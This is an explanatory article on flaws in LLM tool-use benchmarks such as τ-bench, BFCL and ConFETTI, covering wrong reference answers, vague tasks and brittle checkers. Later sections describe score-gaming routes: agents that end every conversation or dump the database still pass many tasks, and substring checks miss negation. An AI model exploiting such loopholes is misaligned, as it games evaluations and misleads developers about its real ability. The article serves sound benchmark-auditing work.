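# Limitations of LLM tool-use benchmarks: annotation errors, simulated environments and reproduction cost

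## How a tool-use benchmark is built and scored

A large language model (LLM) produces only text, so it needs other software to look up a fare, move a file or cancel an order. Developers give the model a set of tools, which are functions that a surrounding program runs at the model's request. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the function and gives its arguments. The program runs the function and adds the response to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the model gives its final answer. Researchers usually call a model working in such a loop an agent.

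Most of these tools are APIs, the interfaces through which a program requests data or an action from a service. Many services now offer their APIs through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes MCP as a uniform way for models to find servers, list the tools on them, pass typed arguments and read the results.

A tool-use benchmark consists of a set of tasks that require a model to use tools and a procedure for deciding whether the model completed them. The score is generally the share of tasks passed, and developers quote it when they compare models. But the score also depends on the benchmark's tools, the answers its makers recorded as correct, and the scoring code, so a low or high score does not always reflect the model's ability.

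### The parts of a task

Each task has a request in ordinary language and a starting state, meaning the accounts, orders, files or flights that exist before the agent acts. The agent gets a list of available tools and, in some benchmarks, a written policy to follow. The benchmark's makers also prepare a reference answer, which the agent never sees and which many papers call the ground truth. It may be a list of correct calls, the data that should exist at the end, or the facts that a good reply must contain. An evaluator, which may be code or a model, marks the finished run as a pass or a fail.

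The model learns what a tool does from its description, or schema, which gives the function's name, its purpose, and the name and type of each argument. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a port of one well-known benchmark to the Inspect testing software, gives a short, complete example. A user playing a game with a die that lands on six 60% of the time asks for the probability of rolling exactly five sixes in twenty rolls. The model has one tool, `calc_binomial_probability`. Its schema requires a whole number n of trials, a whole number k of successes, and a decimal p for the probability of success. The reference answer is a call with n=20, k=5 and p=0.6.

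Schemas can also contain warnings and rules. In a customer service benchmark discussed below, the schema for exchanging items in an online shop includes a reminder that order numbers begin with a # sign and an instruction to get the customer's explicit consent first.

Software called the harness starts the agent, passes its calls to the tools, logs what happens and runs the evaluator at the end. A rollout is one complete attempt by an agent at one task.

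### An airline task from request to verdict

The run described here follows an airline customer service example from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) and extends it to include a new booking.

In one task, a passenger wants to change the destination of a recent reservation from Los Angeles to San Francisco, keeping the same date. If that is impossible, the agent should cancel the trip and book another. A second language model plays the passenger, following instructions that the agent cannot see. The task starts with a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and the simulated time is 3 p.m. on May 15, 2024. The agent has a policy document and thirteen tools, six of which write to the database. The policy rules relevant to this task prohibit changing the flights on a basic economy ticket and allow a passenger to cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking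 it.

The agent first calls `get_reservation_details` with the reservation number, JK9O19. The response shows a basic economy ticket booked at 6 p.m. the previous day, 21 hours ago. The agent therefore has to refuse the change. It can offer to cancel and rebook, but the policy requires it to wait for a clear yes. Once the passenger agrees, it calls `cancel_reservation`, looks for a replacement with `search_direct_flight` and, after another confirmation, calls `book_reservation` with the new flight, the passenger's details and a payment method. The airline functions do not check the restrictions on changes and cancellations, so a call to `update_reservation_flights` on the basic economy ticket would have gone through even though the policy forbids it.

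When the simulated passenger ends the conversation, the evaluator compares the final database with the one the reference answer would produce. The reference answer lists the calls that should write to the database, here one cancellation and one booking. The evaluator also checks that the agent's messages contain any facts the passenger needed, such as a refund amount. Yao and colleagues write the result as r = r_action × r_output, where each factor is 0 or 1, so a run that fails either check fails the task. The number of flight searches and the agent's phrasing outside the required facts don't affect the score. An agent that changed the basic economy ticket directly would produce a different final database and score 0.

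The benchmark score is the average of these verdicts over all tasks. Since a model may succeed in one rollout and fail in the next, Yao and colleagues also report pass^k, the chance that k independent rollouts of the same task all succeed. If c out of n rollouts succeeded, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Three successes in four rollouts give 0.75 for k = 1 and 3/6, or 0.5, for k = 2.

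### The main benchmarks

ToolBench (2023) tests models on real web APIs. *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts 3,451 tools and 126,486 LLM-written tasks in it, though many of the APIs later stopped working. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt ToolBench in March 2024 with stand-ins for the missing services.

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) dates from 2024 and is formally described in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). Salesforce's *BFCL Audio*, which shares some authors with that paper, describes four versions. V1 tested calls by their structure, V2 added functions and prompts from outside contributors, V3 moved to multi-turn conversations, and V4 covers web search, memory and sensitivity to format. V4 came out in July 2025 and is still the newest version listed in a March 2026 release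 of Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* package.

τ-bench, the source of the airline example, comes from Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents. It appeared in June 2024 with 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, added a telecom domain in which the simulated customer has tools too, such as a switch for airplane mode on a mock phone. The current version is τ³-bench, which Barres's *news* page dates to March 18, 2026. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement describes a banking domain with 698 documents to search, a test of voice agents, and corrections to the older tasks.

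Two more benchmarks use MCP. LiveMCPBench, from August 2025, has 95 everyday tasks, such as checking stock prices or analyzing a spreadsheet, and 527 tools on 70 servers. MCP-Atlas, from February 2026 and since revised, has 1,000 tasks written by human experts and 220 tools on 36 servers. Half of its tasks are public and the rest are private.

### Four ways of scoring a run

AST matching checks a model's tool call without running the tool. The evaluator parses the call into an abstract syntax tree, which represents the structure of code without its punctuation and spacing, and compares it with the tree of a reference call. *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025) describes a typical order of checks. The evaluator first confirms that the output is valid JSON, a standard text format for structured data, then checks the functions and parameter names,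 and then the values. *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) describes a very strict implementation in which lists must match in order and a request that needs several calls earns nothing unless all of them are correct. Text arguments are harder to compare because two wordings can mean the same thing, so *CONFETTI* (2025) gives them a graded similarity score and marks everything else right or wrong. Patil and colleagues can cover thousands of functions because they check the structure of a call instead of executing every tool.

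The evaluator can also run the call and compare the result. BFCL assigns the dice question to this method and requires an exact match on the output. The reference call returns about 0.0013. Suppose a model instead asks for the chance of fifteen rolls that are *not* sixes, with k=15 and p=0.4. This is the same event, so the function returns the same number, apart from rounding. The call would pass a comparison of results but fail AST matching. For calls to web services, the procedure in *Reasoning through Exploration* checks whether the API returns a valid response with the right structure.

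State matching applies to tasks that change the environment's data. The evaluator compares the final data with a stored target, as in the airline example, and any sequence of calls that leads to that target passes. BFCL uses state checks for its multi-turn tasks, together with checks on the responses. A related method tests a few conditions instead of a whole database. In the telecom tasks of τ²-bench (Barres et al.), short functions check the final state, for instance whether the customer's phone now has service. τ²-bench allows a task to combine several criteria, including the database comparison, required facts in the agent's messages, and the presence of each reference call somewhere in the run, but the telecom tasks use only the condition checks.

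An LLM judge is a language model used as the evaluator. It suits tasks whose result is a written answer, or whose correct answer changes from day to day. Benchmarks differ in what they show the judge. In LiveMCPBench it receives the task, a list of key points that a successful run must satisfy, the full record of the agent's actions and the tool descriptions, and it returns success or failure. In MCP-Atlas, by Bandi and colleagues, the verdict depends only on the final answer. Each task comes with a list of factual claims, 4.7 on average, and the judge marks each claim as fulfilled (1), partially fulfilled (0.5) or not fulfilled (0). A task passes if the mean is at least 0.75, so an answer that fulfills three of four claims passes. MCP-Atlas also stores a correct sequence of calls for every task, but uses it only to check that the task is solvable and to diagnose failures.

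### Where the tool responses come from

A benchmark that scores single calls by AST matching doesn't need working tools. When a task takes several steps, the agent needs results from its calls, and benchmark makers have three main ways to provide them.

A live tool calls a real outside service during the test. The original ToolBench used live tools, and so does the web search category of BFCL V4, which requires an account with a commercial search service to rerun. MCP-Atlas tasks also call live services, and the agent has to handle whatever they return, including rate limits, results split over many pages and temporary errors. Both MCP benchmarks package their server software in containers, which run the same way on any machine. This keeps the software connecting the agent to a service constant, but the news, weather or prices that the service reports can still change.

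In an LLM-simulated tool, a language model replaces the program behind the schema. It reads the tool's documentation and the agent's call, then writes a plausible response. StableToolBench combines simulation with stored responses and live calls. It first looks for an identical earlier call in a cache of 164,980 saved responses. If it finds none, it tries the real API, and it uses the simulator only if that fails. The simulator, GPT-4 Turbo in the original version, gets the documentation and up to five real calls to the same API as examples. The system then saves the new response so that the same call gets the same reply next time. *Agent Seer* (2026) needs only the tool specifications, not a running service.

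An executable replica is code that imitates a real service and has its own database. The airline and retail tools of τ-bench are Python functions that read and write small JSON databases, and the same call on the same data always has the same effect. For instance, the retail exchange function checks that the order exists and has arrived, that the new items are in stock and match the old ones in type, and that a gift card has enough money to cover any difference in price. It then updates the order. Yao and colleagues kept the databases and rules simpler than their real counterparts, partly to keep them consistent with one another.

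### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set two conditions that must both hold before a pass shows what an agent can do. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark targets. Outcome validity means that the evaluator reports success if and only if the agent completed the task.

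Each "if and only if" can fail in two directions. The task would lack validity if the airline database had no free seats to San Francisco that day, because even a capable agent could not make the booking in the reference answer. It would also lack validity if an agent could reach the right final state by a shortcut, without understanding the policy. Outcome validity fails when the evaluator marks a correct cancellation and rebooking as a failure (a false negative) or an incorrect one as a success (a false positive).

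Wrong reference answers could be classed under either task validity or outcome validity. Zhu and colleagues list checking reference answers under task validity, along with checking the task's set-up. But a wrong reference answer also affects the result, because an agent that does what the passenger and the policy require is marked as failing. Faulty scoring rules are more clearly a matter of outcome validity, since they can reject correct work or accept incorrect work even when the reference answer is right.

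Live tools threaten task validity because they can change or disappear, so a task that was solvable at publication may not be solvable a year later. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend that benchmark makers freeze the environment at release, keep API-based tools available, and stop an evaluation when an API goes down. Simulated tools can undermine task validity in ways that are harder to notice. If their responses differ from those of the real service, an agent may pass or fail because of situations it would never meet in practice.

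Neither definition covers reproduction cost. A benchmark could satisfy both and still take so much money, access and labor to rerun that hardly anyone except its makers ever checks a score.

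## Wrong reference answers and unclear tasks

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes τ-bench's scoring as "rigorous, deterministic", and state matching does give the same verdict whenever the final data are the same. But if the stored answer is wrong, a correct run fails every time, and averaging over repeated runs won't remove the error.

### Annotation errors, underspecified tasks and strict scoring

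An annotation error is a reference answer that is wrong under the task's instructions and rules. An agent can pass such a task only by giving the same wrong answer.

An underspecified task has a correct reference answer, but the benchmark marks other, equally correct outcomes as wrong. The instructions don't give the agent enough information to know which outcome the benchmark's makers intended.

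An overly strict scoring rule is a different problem, because it rejects the intended outcome for its form. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar et al., 2026) describes a model that searches for books with the keywords "haunted house" and "mystery". The reference answer has the same keywords in the opposite order, and BFCL's checker marks the call as wrong because it compares lists position by position. The request is clear and the reference answer is right, so only the comparison needs to be fixed.

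A results table shows all of these as ordinary failures. To tell them apart, someone has to read the request, the policy and the reference answer together. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) did this by hand for every airline and retail task in τ-bench.

In one retail task, a customer wants to exchange a delivered item for the cheapest available version. The shop's policy only allows exchanges for a different option of the same product, but the reference answer exchanges item 8069050545 for itself. This is an annotation error, since the request has a definite answer, item 3609437808.

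In an airline task, the policy allows a compensation certificate for a delayed flight only after the passenger changes or cancels the reservation. The passenger wants to do neither, yet the reference answer includes a $150 certificate. This is also an annotation error, and a worse one, because an agent must break the policy and issue the certificate to pass. An agent that follows the policy leaves the database unchanged and fails.

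A task can also be underspecified when its reference answer breaks no rule. In one task, the simulated customer is told to pay with "the credit card", but the customer's profile contains two credit cards and the benchmark accepts only one. Asking the customer may not help, because the model playing the customer has only the same vague instruction. If the agent in effect picks a card at random, it passes half the time. Its chance of passing four rollouts in a row (pass^4) is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, so the unclear instruction makes the agent look unreliable.

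Some entries that Cuadron and colleagues list as incorrect reference answers better fit the definition of an underspecified task. One retail task accepts "no longer needed" as the reason for a cancellation but not "ordered by mistake", although the policy permits either. In an airline task, the passenger asks for the second-cheapest flight, but two pairs of flights qualify. In both cases, the recorded outcome is acceptable but not the only acceptable one.

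Other entries in their list would probably not change whether a run passes. For reservation FQ8APE, the original reference answer upgrades the cabin, changes the passenger and then adds bags. Cuadron and colleagues replaced this with three permitted orders, but state matching already ignores the order of calls. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench: Airline* (2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.1 passed this task, and it lists the passenger change before the cabin upgrade.

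The appendices contain 24 airline entries and 18 retail entries, but these totals overstate the number of wrong answers. Only about eight of the retail entries replace the outcome a correct run should produce. Two more add an alternative cancellation reason, and the rest mostly reorder calls or change lookups and calculations.

### Scores before and after the τ-bench audit

Cuadron and colleagues estimate that errors capped scores at about 70% in the airline domain and 92% in retail. This implies that about 15 of the 50 airline tasks and 9 of the 115 retail tasks could not be passed. The retail count is close to the eight or so entries with a plainly wrong outcome.

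They also judged the instructions underspecified in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. These counts can be much higher than the ceilings imply because an agent can still pass an unclear task by choosing the accepted option. The same problems carried over to τ²-bench, which kept the airline and retail tasks unchanged.

Cuadron and colleagues, who were at Amazon, did the audit to test SABER, a method they had developed. SABER makes an agent get the customer's confirmation before any call that changes data, reminds the agent of the rules and trims old material from its input. The team corrected the reference answers, added detail to the instructions and released the result as τ-bench Verified. The scores below are for the models without SABER, averaged over three runs with a limit of 30 turns per conversation.

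| Domain | Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks | Change in points |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Airline | GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | +33.6 |
| Airline | Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | +20.8 |
| Airline | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | +9.2 |
| Retail | GPT-5 | 77.1% | 81.4% | +4.3 |
| Retail | Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.3% | 82.3% | +9.0 |
| Retail | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 64.3% | 66.9% | +2.6 |

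GPT-5 came last on the original airline tasks and first on the corrected ones. The original order was weak evidence, because Claude Sonnet 4 led GPT-5 by only six points, or nine rollouts out of 150, and chance alone could produce that gap. The corrected scores are much further apart, with about 20 points between GPT-5 and Qwen3. In retail, Claude Sonnet 4 overtook GPT-5, but by only 0.9 points, or about one task in 115.

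The last column reflects changes to both the reference answers and the instructions. Cuadron and colleagues didn't report a version with only one of the two changes, so we can't isolate the effect of the bad reference answers. A model may have gained because the benchmark stopped rejecting its correct work, or because the simulated customer now told it which card to use.

### How wrong answers distort a score

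Some simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much the wrong answers could explain. Let e be the share of tasks with a wrong reference answer, p the model's success rate on sound tasks, and q its chance of matching a wrong answer. Then

observed score = (1 − e)p + eq.

A perfect agent has p = 1. If it never matches a wrong reference answer, q = 0 and its score is 1 − e. With e = 0.3, this gives the 70% ceiling estimated for the airline tasks. A score well above that ceiling would be a reason to check whether the model had learned the benchmark's wrong answers.

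Wrong reference answers also shrink the gaps between models. Suppose model A solves 90% of sound tasks and model B solves 70%, and neither matches a wrong reference answer. With e = 0.3, their scores are 63% and 49%. The gap falls from 20 points to 14, so a test of the same size is less likely to detect it.

If q is the same for both models, the better one still scores higher on average, but a worse model with a higher q can rank first. Suppose A solves 80% of sound tasks and matches 5% of the wrong reference answers, while B solves 75% and matches 25%. A scores 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 57.5%. B scores 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25, or 60%, and ranks first.

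In general, the ranking reverses when e times B's advantage in q exceeds (1 − e) times A's advantage in p. At e = 0.3, A's 5-point lead in real ability is reversed once B's advantage in q exceeds about 12 points. This could happen if B has a habit that happens to match the wrong answers, such as giving out certificates too freely.

The formula can be solved for q using the airline scores in the table, with the corrected score as an estimate of p and e set to 0.3. The result is about 28% for Qwen3, 3% for Claude Sonnet 4 and −33% for GPT-5. A negative q is impossible, so wrong answers in 30% of the tasks can't account for GPT-5's gain on their own. The clearer instructions probably helped, and chance or more faulty tasks than the ceiling implies may also have contributed.

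Faulty tasks can also mislead researchers about how well a method works. In Cuadron and colleagues' results, correcting the tasks raised SABER's airline gain from 14.0 to 19.7 points for Qwen3 and from 4.7 to 8.2 for Claude Sonnet 4, but lowered it from 17.3 to 3.1 for GPT-5. They nevertheless write that SABER's gains were consistently larger on the corrected tasks. One possible reason for the drop is that SABER's requests for confirmation had been drawing out details that the original instructions left unclear, so GPT-5 had less to gain from asking once the instructions included them.

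### Two other reviews of the airline tasks

Princeton warns on its *τ-bench (airline, original)* leaderboard that 24 of the 50 tasks have known issues, and uses only the other 26 in *τ-bench (airline, clean)*. It excluded tasks for reasons including wrong passenger details, values of the wrong data type, cancellations that the policy forbids, and ambiguous descriptions. Some tasks refer to dates that have already passed in the simulation, so no agent could carry out the request.

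Princeton's count is probably not independent of the Amazon audit. The leaderboard cites the SABER paper, whose appendix also has 24 airline entries.

Each of the two leaderboards has 13 agents. The average score is about 44% on all 50 tasks and 62% on the 26 clean ones. If the agents are the same in both, they passed about 25% of their attempts at the excluded tasks. They sometimes reached the accepted outcome on these tasks, either by guessing what an unclear instruction meant or by making the same mistake as the annotator.

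Scores also vary more on the clean tasks, where they range from 32.1% to 83.1%, than on the full set, where they range from 21.3% to 58.8%. If every agent had passed the faulty tasks equally often, the range on the full set would have been about 27 points instead of 37.5, so the stronger agents must have passed more of the faulty tasks too.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) examined recorded agent runs and reports problems in 25 of the 50 airline tasks. Nine were inconsistent with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing those tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. Since exactly half the tasks were removed, the agents' average pass^5 on them works out to 1.6%. An agent may pass a faulty task once but almost never passes it five times in a row, so faulty tasks distort measures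 of repeated success more than they distort plain averages.

The reviews flag about half of the airline tasks but differ on what is wrong with them. Cuadron and colleagues found 31 underspecified instructions, while the log analysis found eight ambiguous ones. Part of the difference may come from counting each task under only one heading. There is also no sharp line between an instruction that merely leaves out a detail and one where the omission affects the result.

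Removing tasks is quicker than correcting them and doesn't require anyone to agree on a new answer. But it leaves a small test of 26 tasks, each worth almost four percentage points. The remaining tasks may also be easier, for reasons unrelated to errors, than the ones removed. A rise in the average score after removal therefore doesn't reliably measure how much the errors lowered scores.

### The fixes in τ³-bench

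Sierra corrected the benchmark itself in March 2026 with τ³-bench. In its code repository, Sierra lists more than 75 task fixes and credits the analysis by Cuadron and colleagues. The fixes removed incorrect expected actions, clarified ambiguous instructions and changed constraints that no agent could meet. Some added fallback behavior for the simulated customer when its first request fails. The repository lists fixes in the airline, retail and banking domains, while Sierra's announcement mentions airline, retail and telecom. According to the announcement, Sierra also accepted fixes from Anthropic, whose models are among those developers compare on the benchmark.

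In the same announcement, Sierra compared text agents with voice agents and put text agents with reasoning at about 85%. More recent scores are available only for the airline tasks. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, runs these tasks continuously. On November 20, 2026, GPT-5.1 was first with 80.0%, followed by Qwen3.5 397B with 79.5%. OpenRouter labels the data `tau_bench_verified_airline`, which suggests that it uses corrected tasks. The scores also suggest this, since 84 of the 141 entries are at or above 70%, the estimated ceiling for the original version.

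The first 50 entries in the table lie within about six points of each other, and a single entry's score often varies by two or three points from run to run. GPT-5.1 is about a year old. An earlier copy of the table, *τ²-Bench Airline*, had the newer Claude Fable 5 in first place with 79.9%, almost the same score as GPT-5.1.

The best models still fail about one task in five, which OpenRouter interprets as room for improvement. But models that differ widely on other tests score just below 80% here, which could also mean that the benchmark itself is limiting scores. Some faulty tasks may remain, and OpenRouter points to other causes that would hold every model back, including strict text checks and simulated customers that end the conversation too early. Determining how much of the remaining 20% is the models' fault would require reading the failed runs.

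Correcting an answer can also make a task easier to pass for the wrong reason. Once the $150 certificate is removed from the reference answer, the correct outcome is an unchanged database, which an agent that refused every request would also produce.

### Wrong labels in ConFETTI

ConFETTI tests individual tool calls instead of whole customer service conversations. Human annotators wrote its 109 conversations, which contain 506 turns, each with a reference call. Agarwal and colleagues wanted to use it to train a router, a small model that chooses which larger model should handle a request. They noticed errors in the reference calls and reviewed the whole set, using GPT-5 to flag doubtful entries for a person to judge.

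In total, 71 reference calls (14.0%) were corrected. In 14 cases, the reference call used the wrong function. For example, a user asks what their insurance covers, and the reference calls `get_policy`, which returns general information, instead of `get_available_coverage`. Another 21 had a wrong value in a structured argument, such as the number of a checking account when the user had asked about savings. Seven had the wrong text in a free-text argument. In one, the user dictates the subject line "white elephant RSVP", but the reference call has "Secret Santa RSVP".

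The remaining 29 had errors in format, in dates and times, or in following the conversation. One reference call books an appointment at 09:20 UTC when the user wanted 4:20 p.m. Eastern time, which is 20:20 UTC. Another passes a timestamp with the hour 24 to a function that expects only a date.

Agarwal and colleagues handled unclear requests separately, by changing the conversation and keeping the reference call. They did this in 86 entries, 85 of which had an ambiguous date. For example, a user might ask to fly on December 25 without giving a year, while the reference call requires 2023-12-25. A model that chose another year, or sensibly asked which year the user meant, would fail. Adding "2023" to the request fixed this. In the remaining entry, they added "in California" because the reference call assumed that state.

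Nineteen entries needed both kinds of change, so the review altered 138 of the 506 entries, or 27%. Separating the two kinds makes the ConFETTI findings easier to interpret than the τ-bench scores. If no model matched a wrong label, the 71 bad labels would cap the score at 86%. But these labels are not the main reason for low scores. Even with the corrections and a more forgiving checker, the best of eight models was correct on only 48.1% of the 52 ConFETTI entries in the test set, and all eight failed on about a third of them. Those entries may be hard or may contain errors that the review missed.

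Similar problems exist outside tool use. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) reports major errors in the reference outputs of every dataset it studied in which a model reads a document and fills in a fixed set of fields, much as it fills in the arguments of a tool call. Goh and Mueller were introducing a replacement benchmark, so they had some incentive to find fault with the older ones.

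### How the errors get in

Many benchmark makers use a language model to produce their data. Yao and colleagues had one help generate the entries in τ-bench's databases, while people wrote and checked the tasks. This makes it easy to create hundreds of customers with addresses, orders and payment methods, but nobody knows the records well. A person who writes "pay with the credit card" may not have noticed that the profile contains a second credit card, and the instruction seems clear until someone compares it with the data.

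A bug in ordinary code can also introduce errors, and may affect many tasks. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) describes corrections to WorkBench, a 2024 benchmark of office work such as handling email and calendars. For requests about the "last N days", the code that produced the reference answers counted back N days from today instead of N − 1. If today is the 30th, the last seven days begin on the 24th, but the code began on the 23rd.

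Another WorkBench task is to find the person with the fewest overdue tasks. The code left out everyone who had none, so it could never select them even though they were the correct answer. In several more tasks, the reference answer was for a different request.

WorkBench also had tasks with a correct reference answer that the agent couldn't reach with its tools. To assign work to the person with the fewest tasks, the agent had to count everyone's tasks, but the search tool returned at most five results. This is a failure of task validity rather than an annotation error or an unclear request.

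Long policies cause a different kind of error, because the correct outcome can depend on several rules at once. For instance, a passenger can get around the airline's ban on changing basic economy flights by upgrading to economy first. Annotators have to remember the rule, the exception, and the conditions on refunds, free bags and payment methods. In one airline task, the reference answer includes a charge for two bags that should have been free.

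Auditors have to interpret the same policy, and their readings are open to dispute. In one task, a passenger claims that a telephone agent has already approved a cancellation. The original reference answer only looks up the reservation, and Cuadron and colleagues added the cancellation. One could argue that an agent shouldn't cancel a booking on the passenger's word alone, in which case the correction introduced an error.

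Finally, annotators usually write down one way to complete a task. This is harmless when every correct path leads to the same data, but many requests leave small choices open. For example, a passenger who books a new flight may be entitled to free bags but not say how many to add. If the annotator recorded zero, an agent that adds three fails.

Benchmark makers can accept more outcomes, but they have to think of them in advance. In one task, the agent cancels a trip and books another for three passengers. Cuadron and colleagues now accept totals of 0, 3, 6 or 9 bags, but an agent that added one bag for only one passenger would still fail.

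## Scoring rules that misjudge a run

A faulty scoring rule can misjudge a run even when the reference answer is right. It can also misjudge more runs than a single wrong reference answer would, because it applies to many tasks.

### Equivalent calls that fail a match

AST matching needs rules for which differences between two calls matter. The book search in the previous section failed because of the order of two keywords. Agarwal and colleagues found several more kinds of mismatch when they ran BFCL's checker on the output of GPT-5.3-chat.

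In one BFCL task, the reference call requests a list of top players with limit=50 and page=0. The model sent only limit=50. The tool's description gives 0 as the default page, so the two calls do the same thing, but BFCL's checker requires every argument in the reference call and therefore marks the model's call wrong.

Other mismatches come from the way people write dates and text. The checker rejects "15 June" when the reference has "15th June". It also rejects the birth date 1990-05-15T00:00:00 because the reference adds a Z, which marks the time as UTC. Agarwal and colleagues treat the two timestamps as the same instant. That is true only if the tool assumes UTC, though the difference hardly matters for a birth date.

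Some failures come from bugs in the scoring code. Tool schemas often have arguments of the type "object", which hold several named values. BFCL's checker has no entry for this type, so it stops with an error and marks the call as wrong even when the call is identical to the reference.

Agarwal and colleagues wrote a less strict checker that ignores list order, reads default values from the tool's description and compares nested data properly. If a phrase of several words still doesn't match, the checker accepts it when a small language model measures the similarity of the two versions at 0.85 or more. On 2,351 of BFCL's single-turn tasks, this checker accepted 67 calls that BFCL's had rejected and rejected 6 that BFCL's had accepted. GPT-5.3-chat's score rose from 84.1% to 86.7%.

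The differences were much larger on other datasets. The score rose from 17.4% to 82.3% on xLAM-60K, a set of 60,000 function-calling examples, and from zero to 53.2% on ConFETTI. BFCL's developers wrote the checker for their own data, so these figures are weak evidence about the accuracy of BFCL's own leaderboard, but they are a reason to be cautious about using the checker on other datasets.

All these counts depend on the new checker being right. Agarwal and colleagues tested it with unit tests, a manual review of random entries and an LLM judge, but didn't have human labels for the whole set. A similarity threshold may also accept wrong values. The two subject lines from ConFETTI, "Secret Santa RSVP" and "white elephant RSVP", are close in meaning, but the user dictated only one of them.

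A scoring rule can also reject a correct run because of the order of its calls. If a user wants the sales tax on purchases in Chicago, Sacramento and Portland, the agent needs three independent calls, which it can make in any order. An evaluator that requires the reference order would reject five of the six correct orders. *GRAFT* (2026), which presents a method for planning tool use, reports an exact-match score of this kind. It also reports a more lenient measure, the share of steps that respect the dependencies between tools.

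A scoring rule that ignores order altogether would also be a mistake. Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, describe a BFCL task with a simulated car whose engine won't start unless the agent has locked the doors and pressed the brake pedal. An evaluator needs to know which calls depend on which. *M^3-Bench* (2025) groups calls into steps and ignores the order within a step. It can also match a correct call that the agent makes late, after an earlier mistake.

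### An audit of 496 runs

Comparing two checkers shows where they differ, but someone has to read the runs to find out which verdicts are wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat et al., July 2026) reports on 496 runs from four benchmarks. Three experts reviewed the requests, tool calls, tool responses and final data, and decided whether the agent had achieved what the user wanted. They disagreed with the official verdict on 92 runs (18.5%).

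| Benchmark | Agent | Runs | Disagreements | Rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| τ²-bench retail | Kimi-K2.6 | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL V4 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

In τ²-bench, eight of the 11 disagreements were false negatives and three were false positives. Correcting all 11 would raise Kimi-K2.6's score by five runs out of 112, or about 4.5 percentage points. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't give this split for the 81 errors in the other three benchmarks.

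Vaghasiya and colleagues examined 50 multi-turn tasks from BFCL, 25 of which the evaluator had marked as failed. In 20 of those failures, the final data didn't match the reference. Sometimes the agent had left out a required action, but in other cases the data differed only in punctuation or in a field unrelated to the request. They don't say how many failures were of each kind. Liu and Han give an example from the same benchmark in which a task failed because the model wrote "32.0 PSI" and the reference had "32 PSI".

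Zhu and colleagues recommend that state matching cover irrelevant data as well as the fields that matter, because otherwise the evaluator can't detect unwanted side effects. If it checked only the exchanged item in a retail task, for example, an agent could also change the customer's address and still pass. Benchmark makers have to decide which differences are harmless, and if they get this wrong, the benchmark can fail a correct run or pass an incorrect one.

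Vaghasiya and colleagues also describe a τ²-bench task in which a passenger asks to cancel two reservations and asks for the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, so the agent answers $708. It makes all five expected calls, and the final database is correct. But the evaluator fails the run because the reply doesn't contain the text "1628". The $1,628 target includes flights the passenger had asked to cancel.

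Vaghasiya and colleagues attribute this failure to both a wrong target and a brittle text check, but the wrong target is enough to explain it. A person grading the run against $1,628 would also have rejected $708, so a better text check wouldn't fix this annotation error.

Zhu and colleagues point out that substring checks ignore negation, so a reply that the total is *not* 1628 would pass. A reply that listed every possible total would also pass.

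The audit has other limits. It covers one agent per benchmark, and a different agent would make different mistakes and run into different scoring rules. Vaghasiya and colleagues include the $708 case in their retail audit, but the case is about flights and the retail domain is an online shop. Either the audit included some airline tasks or the example came from somewhere else. The review took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes per run. If all three experts read every run, each spent less than four minutes on it on average. The paper also introduces a rival benchmark, Tool-Veritas, which gave the team some incentive to find fault with existing ones.

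### Passing by doing nothing

In one of the three false positives in τ²-bench, a customer asked to return two orders. The agent transferred the customer to a human without calling the return tool. The run passed because the database was left unchanged, as expected, but the experts judged it a failure. If they were right and the shop's policy allowed the returns, the reference answer was also wrong, because it should have included them.

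In July 2025, Zhu and colleagues tested an extreme version of this behavior. Their agent ended every conversation immediately, without reading the policy or looking anything up. It passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, or 19 out of 50, and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks.

An agent that does nothing can pass some tasks in which a passenger asks for something the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse these requests, so the reference answer contains no calls that write to the database. Doing nothing also leaves the database in the correct state, and the agent passes if the task has no required text.

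The do-nothing agent behaves the same way every time, so its pass^k is 38% for any k. Real agents are less consistent and can score lower on this measure of reliability. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured an airline pass^4 of 28% for Kimi-K2-Thinking and 18% for Mistral-Large-3.

Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that printed the whole database. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. The extra passes came from a few tasks whose required text appears word for word in the database.

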